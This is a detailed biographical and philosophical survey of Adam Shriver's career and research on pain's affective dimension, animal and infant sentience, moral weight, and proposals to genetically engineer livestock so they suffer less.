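# Adam Shriver: career and research on pain, animal welfare and moral weight

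## Training, research posts and present position

Adam Shriver is an American philosopher who uses brain research to ask what makes pain bad and how much one kind of being's suffering should count against another's. After finishing a doctorate in 2012, he held fellowships in Canada, the United States and England, did research for Rethink Priorities (an organisation that studies where charitable money does the most good), and spent about five years at a policy institute in Iowa. Most of his academic work concerns animals, but it also covers newborn babies and unresponsive patients, because they too cannot tell anyone how much something hurts.

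According to *Adam Shriver*, a profile in the online philosophers' directory PhilPeople, Shriver's work on these subjects is linked by the idea that pain has a sensory and an affective component, which can be separated. Shriver asks what this means for theories of ethics and well-being. The sensory component is the pain's location, intensity and quality, such as burning or stabbing. The affective component is its unpleasantness, which makes pain bother the person who has it. The two usually occur together, but in a post for the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, on the author page *Adam Shriver*, Shriver pointed to patients who report feeling pain and not finding it unpleasant. Some had taken morphine. Others had terminal cancer and had undergone a cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small part of the brain's cingulate cortex. A very few had pain asymbolia, a condition that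 follows damage to another region, the insula. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett had noted, these reports conflict with two things nearly everyone believes, that a pain is something we mind and that we know when we are having one. Either these patients are wrong to think they are in pain, or some pains do not bother the person who has them.

The distinction matters for animals because a creature can detect an injury and pull away from it, perhaps without minding it. Whether it minds is a question about its sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Even if a hen and a cow are both sentient, someone with a fixed budget for improving farms still has to decide how the suffering of one compares with the suffering of the other. Philosophers call this a question of moral weight, meaning how much one being's interests or experiences count compared with another's.

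### Education

Shriver earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Iowa State University and a master's at Texas A&M University. Shriver's *Curriculum Vitae* of February 2021 gives no years for either degree, but it lists two early publications, both from 2005, written with Colin Allen, a philosopher of animal minds. One is a chapter on how to decipher animal pain, with two further co-authors. The other is a reply to Peter Carruthers, who had doubted that it matters much whether animals are conscious. In the same year, the Society for Philosophy and Psychology gave Shriver its William James Award for the best graduate student paper, and the prize talk was on the neural correlates of suffering.

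Shriver earned a doctorate in 2012 from the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology program at Washington University in St. Louis. In the dissertation, *The Asymmetry Thesis*, Shriver argued that pleasure and pain contribute to well-being in radically different ways. John Doris, who works on moral psychology, chaired the committee, which also included the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver, the happiness theorist Dan Haybron and the psychologist Simine Vazire. Shriver's 2009 paper on genetically removing the suffering from livestock pain had already received some press attention, and Shriver had written an invited opinion piece on the idea for the *New York Times* in February 2010.

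### Fellowships in Canada, Pennsylvania and Oxford

Shriver's first post after the doctorate was a year (2012-13) at the University of Western Ontario, split between the Rotman Institute of Philosophy and the Brain and Mind Institute. Shriver lists no publications dated 2012 or 2013, but the talks and posters from those years show a new interest in patients, including a 2013 poster on brain imaging and decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Papers followed in 2014, including two journal articles on the asymmetry between pleasure and pain.

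From 2013 to 2017 Shriver was at the University of Pennsylvania, as a postdoctoral fellow in medical ethics and a visiting fellow at its Center for Neuroscience & Society. (These dates come from his curriculum vitae; the university's alumni page, *Adam Shriver*, lists him in the class of 2015.) There his work turned to neuroethics, the study of the moral questions that brain research raises, and he formed lasting collaborations with the bioethicist Syd Johnson and the philosopher Andrew Fenton. In June 2016 he organised a workshop in Philadelphia on the neuroethics of animal research, with $25,000 from a foundation that supports alternatives to animal experiments and $5,000 from the university. He and Johnson presented a report on the workshop at the International Neuroethics Society's meeting, where it won a poster prize. They also wrote together about pain in newborns. With Fenton, Shriver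 wrote a handbook chapter on animal minds. All three then joined a group that asked whether animals need their own version of the Belmont Report, the American statement of principles for research on human subjects. Springer published their edited book, *Neuroethics and Nonhuman Animals*, in 2020. Shriver's chapter discusses the role of neuroscience in precautionary, probabilistic and precise accounts of sentience.

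Some of Shriver's work at Pennsylvania was more combative. When the US National Institutes of Health reviewed the ethics of its primate research, he wrote to the *Washington Post* in September 2016 that an ethics review was still needed. In the title of a January 2017 piece for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, he complained that the review had left out the ethics.

Shriver spent the rest of 2017 as a fellow at the University of British Columbia's W. Maurice Young Centre for Applied Ethics. The fellowship brought animal welfare science into his work through Daniel Weary, with whom he later led a $50,000 project on public attitudes to gene editing for animal welfare. He ran two workshops in Vancouver in autumn 2018, one on assessing pain in those who cannot speak and one on pain, affect and opioids, and taught agricultural ethics at the university again in 2021. A 2017 grant of £20,000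 from the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for a systematic review of research on the affective dimension of pain and its moral significance. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and Rethink Priorities writes much of its research for people in it.

Shriver was a research fellow at Oxford from 2018 to 2020, at both the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The work on infants became empirical there. Shriver co-wrote two 2019 papers with Rebeccah Slater, a neuroscientist who measures pain in babies, and Dominic Wilkinson, a newborn-care doctor and ethicist. One was an experimental study of how infants respond to painful stimuli, and the other discussed the right to pain relief. In November 2019, Shriver and the philosopher Katrien Devolder organised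 a workshop on the ethics of gene editing animals.

In May 2019, Shriver held another workshop, this one in London, with the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), a British charity, on a £5,217 grant from Open Philanthropy. It examined what newer methods of assessing animals' mental states imply for ethics and the law. Brexit prompted the workshop. As Shriver explained on the Oxford blog, article 13 of the Lisbon Treaty had since 2009 required the United Kingdom to pay full regard to animals' welfare on the ground that they are sentient. British members of parliament then voted against carrying this provision into domestic law, and a public controversy followed.

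Shriver also began working on food policy at Oxford. A £10,000 fellowship in 2019 supported work on the ethics of state strategies for reducing meat consumption, and a blog post from his Oxford years discusses whether meat should lose its current status under Britain's value added tax rules. In the available record, this work is the closest link to his next job.

### The Harkin Institute and Rethink Priorities

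That job was in Des Moines, at Drake University's Harkin Institute for Public Policy and Citizen Engagement, which continues the policy interests of former Iowa senator Tom Harkin. According to the Harkin Institute's *Meet Dr. Adam Shriver*, he joined as a research fellow in 2021 to work on a "good food plan" for Iowa with funding from the Kellogg Foundation, and became interim director of wellness and nutrition policy in 2022. He later became the permanent director, but the biography gives no date. At Drake he also taught biomedical ethics and the ethics of food and artificial intelligence.

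Shriver's research with Rethink Priorities overlapped with his work at the Harkin Institute in Iowa. Rethink Priorities' *Adam Shriver* dates the organisation's Moral Weight Project, on how to compare welfare across species, from May 2021 to October 2022. Shriver joined the institute in 2021 and became interim director in 2022. He also helped to write up a Rethink Priorities workshop on pain held in April 2023, when he had been running the wellness and nutrition program for at least some months. Before the Moral Weight Project began, he had given a talk on comparing well-being between species at Duke University in November 2019.

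The institute's own work turned instead to water and cancer. On 16 April 2025 the Harkin Institute and the Iowa Environmental Council, an alliance of environmental groups, announced a joint project on agriculture's part in the state's cancer rates. According to Public News Service (2025), Shriver complained at the launch that some groups wanted to limit the conversation to personal behaviour such as smoking, drinking and using tanning beds.

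The Iowa Environmental Council and the Harkin Institute published the result, *Environmental Risk Factors and Iowa's Cancer Crisis*, on 25 March 2026. Five of its seven lead authors are from the council, and the other two, including Shriver, are from the institute. The three further co-authors include the oncologist Richard Deming and Sue Mattison, a cancer epidemiologist who was then Drake's provost. The report starts from Iowa's high rate of new cancer cases, which between 2017 and 2021 was 491.8 a year per 100,000 people, after adjusting for age, compared with 444.4 nationally.

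The team reviewed the published research separately for pesticides, nitrate, radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground) and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. More than a dozen outside experts commented on the drafts. The two organisations and the Iowa Farmers Union also held 16 listening sessions around the state. More than 550 people came, and 303 of them filled in an anonymous survey, in which farm chemicals were the top environmental worry, followed by contaminated drinking water. According to the report, all the sessions took place in the summer of 2025, but according to the press release, Iowa Environmental Council's *New Report Finds Ties Between the Most Common Cancers in Iowa* (2026), they ran into early 2026.

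The main finding is that research links these exposures, all present in Iowa, to cancers that are common there. In the release, Shriver told Iowans who had worried about water and farm chemicals that "they were right to be concerned". That is fair in the sense that published evidence supports the worry, but the team did not trace Iowa's extra cases to pollution. The Iowa Environmental Council and the Harkin Institute caution that such associations do not necessarily prove causation, and Iowa Starting Line (2026) also described the nitrate results as associations and not definitive causation. The evidence is much firmer for radon, a known cause of lung cancer. An interim University of Iowa study cited in the report found that demographic and behavioural factors explain much of the state's high cancer rate, but not all of it. Pollution may account for some of the rest, but so might other factors.

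Earlier in March 2026, the institute had proposed rules on fertilisers, animal feeding operations and farm drainage. *Harkin Institute Proposes Policies To "Dramatically Improve Iowa's Waterways"* (Koons, 2026) quotes a foreword in which Shriver predicted a dramatic improvement in the state's waterways if Iowa followed the proposals. Shriver also wrote a newsletter, *Canary in a Cornfield*, and the politics site Bleeding Heartland republished several of its essays on the author page *Adam Shriver*. Two of the essays answer Ken Rozenboom, a Republican state senator who on 1 April called the connection between nitrates and cancer a myth.

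### Present position

Shriver no longer directs the program. He still had the title of director in the release of 25 March 2026 and in the byline of the essay on Rozenboom's April speech. On 9 June 2026 the Harkin Institute announced that Mattison would be interim director from 9 July, filling "an open role left behind" by the "former" director. It did not name the former director or explain the vacancy, but it promised a national search. That search has since ended. The institute's *Meet Victoria Brenton, MPH* introduces the new director of wellness and nutrition policy, who came from the state's health department and had once worked on Senator Harkin's staff.

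The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Dr. Adam Shriver* lists him as a board member, his one current affiliation on record. The page still gave his Harkin title in July 2026. The institute tries to quantify how much different conditions affect animals' welfare, and its board gives strategic guidance, according to its *Our team* page. Searches of the web and the news up to early December 2026 found no public statement of a new post.

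## What brain research says about suffering in animals and infants

Shriver answers Dennett's puzzle by arguing that the two everyday beliefs concern different parts of pain. We know when we are having the sensation, and we mind the unpleasantness. In the blog post *Pain for Ethicists*, Shriver explains that pain signals split as they travel up from the spinal cord into at least two pathways, one sensory and one affective. The affective pathway underlies both the unpleasantness and how much we want to avoid the pain. In people who report a pain that does not bother them, only the sensory pathway is active. If other animals have the same division, researchers can look for suffering itself and not just a reaction to injury.

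### What the human cases show

Cingulotomy damages the anterior cingulate cortex, and asymbolia results from damage to the insula. Both regions belong to the affective pathway. Taken alone, though, the patients' reports could simply mean that the damage weakens the pain, since people mind a weak pain less.

In *Minding Mammals*, Shriver (2006) drew on two further findings that make this explanation less likely. The first is a reverse case, in which a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex, part of the sensory pathway, felt something "clearly unpleasant" somewhere between fingertips and shoulder but could not describe it, locate it exactly or say how strong it was. In the second, Pierre Rainville's group put hypnotized volunteers' hands in painfully hot water (47°C). When the hypnotist suggested that the water was more unpleasant, the volunteers rated it as more unpleasant but equally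 intense. Brain scans showed that activity in the anterior cingulate rose and fell with the unpleasantness.

The evidence that pain can be unpleasant without a clear sensation is weaker. When the hypnotist suggested a stronger sensation, the unpleasantness also increased, so this evidence comes mostly from one patient. Nearly all the human evidence consists of what people say about their pain, and rats can't give such reports.

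### The lesion experiments

Perry Fuchs's team at the University of Texas at Arlington found a way around this. Rats normally prefer the dark. The team tied off a spinal nerve to make each rat's left paw oversensitive, then put the rat in a chamber with a dark half and a light half. They shocked the sore paw when the rat was in the dark half, and gave the other paw shocks of equal strength when it was in the light half. The rats began spending much more time in the light. After the team destroyed the anterior cingulate, the rats returned to roughly their old preference for the dark, yet they still pulled the paw away when shocked. Shriver reads this as the rat's version of feeling pain and not minding it, because the lesion spared the reflex but removed the motive to go elsewhere.

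The results of an experiment on monkeys are closer to the human reports. The monkeys could let go of a button to escape intense heat, but they lost a food reward if they did. In a separate task, they earned a reward for pressing a button when the heat dropped from painful to harmless. After damage to an area that feeds into the insula, the monkeys stopped escaping the heat but could still tell painful heat from harmless heat. In a third experiment, also on rats, Joshua Johansen and Howard Fields injected an excitatory chemical into the anterior cingulate, which made the rats avoid a place where nothing painful had happened. A blocking chemical stopped rats from learning to avoid a place where something painful had happened.

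Shriver's argument from these results has four steps:

1. In humans, suffering from pain means minding it, and minding it depends on the affective pathway.
2. All mammals have an anterior cingulate cortex, and in the species studied so far it seems to do a similar job.
3. Damage to the affective pathway in rats and monkeys removes avoidance but leaves detection, as it seems to in people.
4. So it is reasonable, though not certain, to believe that other mammals suffer from pain.

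The moral conclusion also requires the premise that we should treat relevantly similar cases alike. Earlier arguments from analogy listed features that humans and animals share, such as nerve cells that respond to injury. But sea slugs have those too, and even a decapitated cockroach can learn to hold its legs away from an electrified solution. Shriver's argument is better because it relies on the feature that, in people, separates pain that bothers them from pain that does not. It is less informative about birds and fish, which have no anterior cingulate, though Shriver thought it premature to conclude that they have nothing that serves the same function.

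### Whether avoidance has to be conscious

The third step is open to doubt because a rat might learn to avoid a place without feeling anything. Allen (2004) pointed out in *Animal pain* that even a spinal cord cut off from the brain can support complex learning. Shriver answered that consciousness may still play a part in more demanding kinds of learning, and that experiments could show which kinds.

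Peter Carruthers had a more general objection. In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* (2005), he defended a higher-order theory, on which an experience feels like something only if whoever has it can think about it as one of their own mental states. Few animals, if any, are likely to have that ability. Carruthers then compared a person choosing a ripe tomato with a monkey choosing a ripe fruit. Both see red, take it as a sign of ripeness and want ripe fruit. The person's experience is also conscious, but the person would have made the same choice if it were not. By the same reasoning, a rat could leave the dark half of the chamber because its brain registers something bad there, whether or not the rat feels anything.

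Shriver and Allen replied in "Consciousness Might Matter Very Much" (2005) that Carruthers's theory matters more for ethics than he had recognised, and that he had not given adequate grounds for rejecting simpler theories on which many animals are conscious. They also argued that if consciousness explains none of the behaviour we share with animals, it may do nothing in us either, which would undermine some of his own evolutionary arguments for the theory. This last criticism is the sharpest, but Carruthers had already accepted much of it by allowing that consciousness might be "almost epiphenomenal" in humans, meaning that it has almost no effects. He also thought that animals might deserve sympathy even if their pains do not feel like anything.

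A year later, in *Minding Mammals*, Shriver put more weight on the burden of proof. He argued that if you have good reason to think your neighbour's children are in a burning house, uncertainty doesn't excuse doing nothing. He also complained that nobody had explained what research could support or refute Carruthers's theory. That complaint is somewhat weaker now, because the philosopher David Rosenthal, who also holds a higher-order theory, describes an experimental strategy for showing that some animals have conscious states in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025). Jonathan Birch argues in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (2022) that one form of materialism leaves it indeterminate which animals are conscious. If that form of materialism is right, even good lesion experiments could not settle the matter.

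### Fish and the cortex

One might conclude from the anterior cingulate's importance in mammals that animals without a cortex feel no pain, as Brian Key did in "Why fish do not feel pain" (2016). Striedter (2016), in "Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain", sums up the argument: humans need a neocortex to experience pain consciously, and fish don't have one.

In *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, Shriver (2016) replied that a cortical region could be "necessary" for pain in two senses. In the weaker sense, knocking out the region immediately leaves a person unable to feel pain. Shriver agreed that some regions are necessary in this sense. In the stronger sense, no human could ever feel pain without the region, however long the brain had to adapt. Key needs the stronger claim to draw any conclusion about fish, and studies of brain damage count against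 it for each region Shriver considered.

The insula is the best example. The patients with asymbolia in the classic reports had damage on only one side. Two later studies described patients with extensive damage on both sides who still reported pain. Key objected that some insula tissue might have survived and that nobody had scanned these patients to check. But in a 2009 study, Robert Coghill's laboratory had scanned patients with damage on one side and found no detectable activity in the insula on either side, although the patients still reported both the sensation and the unpleasantness of pain. Other areas were more active than usual, which suggests the brain can rewire itself.

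These findings also complicate Shriver's earlier use of asymbolia, since insula damage evidently does not always stop people from minding pain. In an online discussion, Shriver called the link between specific brain regions and unpleasantness "pretty complicated and controversial", but said there is plenty of evidence that the unpleasantness of pain can be separated from its sensation.

Key's fallback was that other parts of the cortex take over. The extra activity in Coghill's patients was in the cortex, so the scans can't rule this out. Shriver proposed asking instead whether the cortex makes possible any pain behaviour that fish lack. Learning to avoid a place where something painful happened is among the best measures of pain in laboratory mammals, and birds, reptiles and fish can all do it. He cautiously concluded that the cortical pain areas elaborate on processes that other vertebrates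 have too.

This is a good reply to Key, but it is incomplete. Shriver noted that only some kinds of aversive learning seem to need awareness in humans, but he cited no evidence that fish are capable of those kinds. He also assumed that conscious pain affects behaviour, which Carruthers doubts. Other commentators on Key's article disagreed with one another. Rose (2016), in *Pain in fish*, sided with Key, while the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio maintained that human feelings do not depend only on the cortex.

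### Pleasure, pain and animal experiments

Even if we knew which animals suffer, we would still have to decide how their suffering weighs against the benefits people get from causing it. Shriver's answer builds on his dissertation, *The Asymmetry Thesis* (2012). In his follow-up paper on animals, *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain to Animal Welfare* (2014), he rejected three versions of the view that pleasure and pain are symmetrical, naming them after Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick.

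On the Epicurean view, pleasure is just the absence of pain. Shriver answered that the two depend on different parts of the brain. Scans show at least sixteen regions active in both, but a region can be active without being needed for either. Damage to the ventral pallidum can leave people unable to feel pleasure, while damage to the cingulate or insula can make pain less unpleasant.

On the Benthamic version, a unit of enjoyment adds as much to well-being as a unit of suffering takes away. Shriver challenged this with a study in which people recorded their feelings for 56 days. On days with similar numbers of good and bad events, they reported more negative feeling than positive. He also cited research on marriage, in which lasting and satisfied couples had about five positive interactions for each negative one. But this evidence may show only that bad events produce more feeling than good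 ones do, not that each unit of bad feeling counts for more.

In 1979, the philosopher James Griffin raised the related problem that if pain matters more, we can adjust the scale so that three units of pleasure balance one of pain, which preserves the symmetry. Shriver replied that changing the units cannot remove the difference between pleasure and pain, because they are connected differently to desire. This is his case against the Sidgwickian version of symmetry, on which whatever is true of enjoyment and well-being is also true of suffering and ill-being.

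His evidence is that wanting and liking can change independently. Former addicts chose solutions with small amounts of morphine over salt water, although they reported no extra pleasure. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still made pleased faces at sugar but would not go to get it. Rats on amphetamines frantically pressed a lever for sugar pellets that they liked no more than before. Shriver argued that suffering is different because nobody can suffer without some desire for it to stop, and interfering with the anterior cingulate seems to change the unpleasantness and the desire together.

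The comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers studying pleasure in rats can measure liking (by the animal's face) separately from wanting (by how hard it works). The pain experiments Shriver cites have to use avoidance to measure both dislike and the desire to avoid pain, so they could not have detected one without the other. Human reports might help, but in *Pain for Ethicists* Shriver later listed as an open question whether some patients still dislike their pain and have lost only the desire to avoid it. If any do, suffering and desire are separable. Shriver concedes in the 2014 paper that future results could undermine the thesis.

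Shriver concluded that experiments that cause animals some suffering might be justified if they can be expected to prevent more suffering than they cause, as with research on pain or anxiety. Research on pleasure might be justified too, because people who can't feel pleasure are often miserable. Testing cosmetics on animals would not be justified if the products only make people slightly happier. Shriver's view is that no number of slightly happier customers could outweigh the animals' suffering, whereas a traditional utilitarian has to accept that enough of them would.

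Brain research alone can't show that no amount of pleasure outweighs another individual's suffering. Shriver accepts that people trade pleasure against pain within their own lives, as when they decide a party is worth tomorrow's hangover. He treats trades between individuals differently because he thinks the value of a pleasure depends on how much someone wants it, while the badness of suffering is fixed. That makes pleasures hard to compare, but it doesn't stop them from counting against someone else's pain. Griffin's point still applies: even if a pain counted a thousand times as much as a pleasure, enough pleasure would outweigh it. To rule that out, Shriver needs a moral premise about what we may do to one individual for the benefit of others.

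Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, separates two questions: whether equal amounts of good and bad affect a person's well-being equally, and whether equal amounts of well-being and ill-being matter equally morally. Shriver's evidence bears mainly on the first, but his conclusion about experiments depends on the second. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* tries to answer another objection, that any such asymmetry is an accident of evolution and need not hold for future beings. This objection has little bearing on laboratory animals, which evolution has already shaped.

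### Newborns

Both infant papers that Shriver co-wrote at Oxford appeared online in late 2018 and in print in 2019. Hospital staff judge babies' pain largely by their faces. In *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation*, Green, Hartley and colleagues (2018) investigated when babies' facial expressions begin to differ between a painful event and a harmless one. They filmed 105 infants, aged between 28 and 41 weeks' gestation, during a heel prick that each needed for a blood test. Before the prick, they set off the same device against the foot but turned it so that the blade missed. Observers who didn't know which event they were watching scored brow bulging, eye squeezing and the furrow beside the nose over the next 30 seconds.

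Overall, 69% of the infants reacted to the prick and 24% to the harmless version. The youngest reacted about equally to both. The reactions diverged at about 33 weeks, and a clear difference in brain activity emerged at about the same age. Among infants with brain recordings, 1 of the 8 younger than 32 weeks showed the pattern specific to painful stimuli, compared with 27 of the 33 older than 33.9 weeks.

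The youngest babies may still feel pain. A later study, *Premature infants display discriminable behavioral, physiological, and brain responses* (2021), combined brain activity, behaviour and bodily responses such as heart rate. A computer model using all of these measures could distinguish painful from harmless events with 78–79% accuracy, even at 28–31 weeks. Neither study measures unpleasantness, however. Distinguishing a prick from a touch is closer to what the sensory pathway does, and researchers can't give newborns the choice that Fuchs gave the rats.

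Moultrie, Shriver and colleagues (2018) argued in *A universal right to pain relief*, a comment in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, that infants have as much right to safe and effective pain relief as anyone else, and perhaps more, because early pain may alter the developing brain. The comment accompanied a trial by Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues (2018), *Analgesic efficacy and safety of morphine*, which tested oral morphine in premature babies having an eye examination. The researchers stopped the trial early because morphine more than doubled the risk of apnoea (pauses in breathing), so they never learned whether it relieved the pain. Moultrie, Shriver and colleagues accepted that the same risk might be worth taking for severe pain, such as pain after surgery.

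### Acting without knowing who is sentient

Shriver (2020) returns to the burning building example in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, this time with animals inside. He imagines a fire crew that can save ten cows, fifteen chickens, fifty fish or seventy ants. One member has brought a neuroscience textbook, and Shriver asks whether the crew should read it on the way.

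A precise account of sentience deals with uncertainty by using the best available evidence to draw a line between sentient animals and the rest. The philosopher Gary Varner, for example, compiled a checklist that included pain receptors, a brain connected to them and a response to painkillers. It led him to include most vertebrates but, among invertebrates, only cephalopods such as octopuses. Within two years, researchers had found pain receptors in several more species. Allen also pointed out that we need a theory to tell us which similarities matter, and there is still no agreement on one. If the line is in the wrong place, the law may leave sentient animals without protection. Shriver thinks precise accounts can offer guidance but should not directly decide policy.

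For basic legal protection, Shriver prefers a precautionary account that draws on Birch's rule that the law should protect a whole order of animals once sound experiments have found at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. Decapods, the order that includes crabs and lobsters, would qualify because some of them trade off avoiding harm against other things they want. Protecting them could be costly for the fishing industry, but Shriver considers it much worse to treat sentient animals as insentient than the reverse. Brain research has a smaller role here than it had in *Minding Mammals*. Behaviour alone could be enough to meet Birch's standard, and we could probably learn little from facts about the brain without some idea of how they relate to behaviour.

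The fire crew, however, can't protect every animal. For such choices, Shriver recommends a probabilistic account, which assigns each kind of animal a probability of being sentient. Suppose the crew are certain that cows are sentient and think there is a 50% chance that fish are. Saving the 50 fish would then save 25 sentient animals on average, compared with ten for the cows. That calculation still assumes that a sentient fish's life matters as much as a cow's.

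## Editing pain out of farm animals: the argument and the surveys

Shriver's proposal for farm animals does not depend on comparing species. If factory farming is going to continue, he argued, we should change the animals so that they suffer less from it. Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, called for replacing them with animals genetically engineered to lack the affective dimension of pain. Such an animal would still pull away from an injury but would not mind it. In condensed form, the argument is:

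1. We should prevent unnecessary suffering when we can.
2. Factory farming causes a great deal of it.
3. Too few people will give up meat to put an end to it.
4. Livestock without the affective dimension of pain would suffer less on the same farms.
5. People would eat meat from these animals if it relieved them of responsibility for suffering and cost them little, and farmers could supply it on those terms.
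6. So we ought to replace current livestock with these animals.

Shriver would rather people stopped eating factory-farmed meat, so his argument depends heavily on the third premise. His evidence was that Americans ate 190 pounds of meat per person in 1975, when Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, and 222 pounds in 2007. These figures show that campaigners were losing, but not why. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, commenting on Shriver's blog post about the paper, also called *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, thought falling prices probably explained the rise, and that activism had slowly made people more aware of what happens on factory farms.

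In the paper's abstract, Shriver writes that everyone concerned with animal welfare should agree with the proposal. He is more cautious in the body, where he accepts that several of the premises could turn out to be false and asks only that people investigate them and take the idea seriously.

### The mouse experiments

The fourth premise rests on two experiments with knockout mice, which are mice with particular genes disabled. Feng Wei, Min Zhuo and colleagues (2002) removed two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help nerve cells in the anterior cingulate strengthen their connections after an injury. The mice reacted normally to a hot floor, to heat on the tail and to pressure. But when the researchers injected formalin, an irritant, into a paw, the mice licked the paw much less over the next few hours than ordinary mice. Injecting the anterior cingulate with a chemical that boosts the same signalling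 process restored the licking, which suggests that this region was responsible for the difference.

These mice lost some of their persistent pain but kept their response to short, sharp pain. A similar change might help a sow whose joints have deteriorated in a narrow stall, but it would do less for an animal during branding or a botched slaughter. Shriver acknowledged this limit and thought the change would still be an improvement. He also acknowledged that licking is a doubtful measure of unpleasantness, since the spinal cord can produce many such behaviours without the brain.

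The other experiment used a better measure, whether mice learned to avoid a place where they had received formalin. Zhou-Feng Chen's group looked for genes highly active in the anterior cingulate but not in other parts of the brain, and in 2008 they disabled one of them, the gene for a small protein called P311. These mice also responded normally to heat and pressure, but they did not learn to avoid the place. Shriver concluded that disabling the gene strongly reduces the affective dimension of pain without changing immediate reactions.

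Another possible explanation is that the mice minded the pain but could not learn where it had happened. Shriver expected the engineered animals to lack "the capacity for certain forms of learning", and the test as he describes it can't distinguish a mouse that doesn't suffer from one that suffers and fails to learn. He had no results from cows or pigs, and he noted that the effects of a knockout in mice do not always carry over to more complex species. He still thought researchers were probably very close to finding a suitable gene, if they had not found one already.

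### Objections to painless livestock

Shriver presented the idea to the public in a February 2010 *New York Times* piece, "Not Grass-Fed, but at Least Pain-Free". HuffPost quoted his view that "We are most likely stuck with factory farms". The American Prospect's *Sanitizing Nature* called the piece part of a never-ending quest to get rid of our guilt about industrial agriculture.

Many critics thought the change would entrench factory farming. Kazez's *Letters on Shriver* (2010) reprints a letter from the ranchers Nicolette Hahn Niman and Bill Niman, who wrote that Americans were just coming to agree that conditions had to improve. They feared that barbaric treatment would become acceptable if the animals could not feel it. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* also argues that such changes leave the oppression of farm animals untouched. A commenter on Shriver's blog post asked whether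 footage of suffering animals might be the best hope of ending the industry, in which case removing the suffering would weaken the case for ending it.

Shriver gave the commenter three answers. He said that such footage had achieved little against culture, tradition and a rich industry, and that the health and environmental arguments against factory farms would remain. He also did not think it acceptable to let millions of animals suffer in the meantime, even if painless animals did delay reform. This last answer is persuasive if reform is unlikely, but if reform is close, a long delay could cause more suffering than the engineering prevents.

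None of this addresses the Nimans' fear that conditions would get worse. Shriver conceded in the paper that approving one engineered animal could open the way to others designed only for profit, and that people might treat animals more carelessly if they believed the animals could not suffer. As a safeguard, he proposed the philosopher Bernard Rollin's principle that genetically engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock, but someone would have to enforce it.

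Figdor also objected that an animal that doesn't care about its pain is in danger for its whole life. Shriver replied in the paper that the reflexes would remain, and that Chen's mice had survived without complications, at least in cages. He thought the caged mice were a good model for sows and veal calves, which spend most of their lives in pens too small for them to hurt themselves much. He allowed that engineered animals might bruise more, which lowers the quality of the meat, and that protecting them could cost money. *Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009) goes further and asks why a merely physical injury should matter to an animal whose well-being consists only of pleasure and pain.

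Shriver's reply works best for the most closely confined animals, which strengthens the worry about entrenchment. An animal that can't learn to avoid harm is safest in a small pen, so its owner would have a new reason to keep it there.

Pain is also only part of what farm animals suffer. Faunalytics' *Pain-Free Animals* criticized the proposal for ignoring mental anguish, and The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009) reported Singer's comment that cruelty is hardly the industry's only flaw. Shriver agreed that the industry has other flaws. He said the effect on anguish depends on how broad the genetic change is. The anterior cingulate is also involved in anxiety, depression and social pain, and mother mammals stop responding to their young's cries after researchers remove it. A broad change might therefore spare a dairy cow distress when the farmer takes her calf away, but perhaps by removing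 her attachment to the calf. A narrow change would leave her fear and distress as they are. Kazez (2009) doubted that even the hurt of physical pain lies entirely in the affective dimension.

### From painless animals to smaller changes

By 2018 Shriver was putting more weight on changes that remove a particular cause of suffering. *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare* (Shriver and McConnachie, 2018) discusses cattle that never grow horns, chickens with blunt beaks, and animals that resist diseases such as mastitis (a painful inflammation of the udder), tuberculosis and avian flu. Hornless cattle would not need dehorning, and blunt-beaked chickens might not need beak trimming. The paper still discusses painless livestock, but among its more speculative ideas. One of these is that it might be possible to breed animals whose pain can be switched on when they need it and off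 when they don't. The idea comes from John Wood's research on people and mice born unable to feel pain, which shows that drugs that block the body's own opioids can restore the feeling.

In their 2018 paper, Shriver and McConnachie also respond more fully to people who think that engineering wrongs animals even if they suffer less. Tom Regan, the best-known defender of animal rights, held that raising animals for food violates their rights however they feel. Shriver had replied in 2009 that if people will go on eating meat, the choice is between violating animals' rights while also making them suffer and only violating their rights. The 2018 paper adds Regan's own "worse-off principle", under which, if we must override the rights of one group or another, we should spare the group whose members would suffer the greater harm. Regan could reply that the principle applies only when we have to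 override someone's rights, and nobody has to eat meat. But the argument holds if the choice is only between two kinds of farm.

Other critics appeal to an animal's integrity, meaning its wholeness, or to its dignity. Shriver and McConnachie reply that what is good for an individual must connect with something it could care about, and a pig has no concept of integrity. They also imagine a choice between creating a genetically modified animal with a good life on balance and creating an intact animal with a miserable one. They argue that anyone who gives integrity some weight of its own must sometimes choose the miserable animal, which they find unacceptable. A defender of integrity could avoid this conclusion by giving integrity weight only when comparing lives that are worth living.

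Hadley objects that modified animals would still have basic biological preferences, and that these can give the animals moral claims on us apart from their welfare. The reply about integrity does not obviously answer this objection, because preferences belong to the animal.

Shriver and McConnachie concede that a large shift to plant-based diets or lab-grown meat would be ethically better, partly because it would use less land and produce far less greenhouse gas. They support gene editing anyway because neither shift is certain and laboratories are already editing livestock for human benefit. If that work continues, they want people who care about welfare to have a say in it. They also address the worry that genetic resistance to disease could allow closer confinement, as antibiotics presumably did by reducing some diseases on farms. Their answer relies rather heavily on voluntary promises.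 They argue that large companies have been promising better conditions and that the public would not easily let them go back on it.

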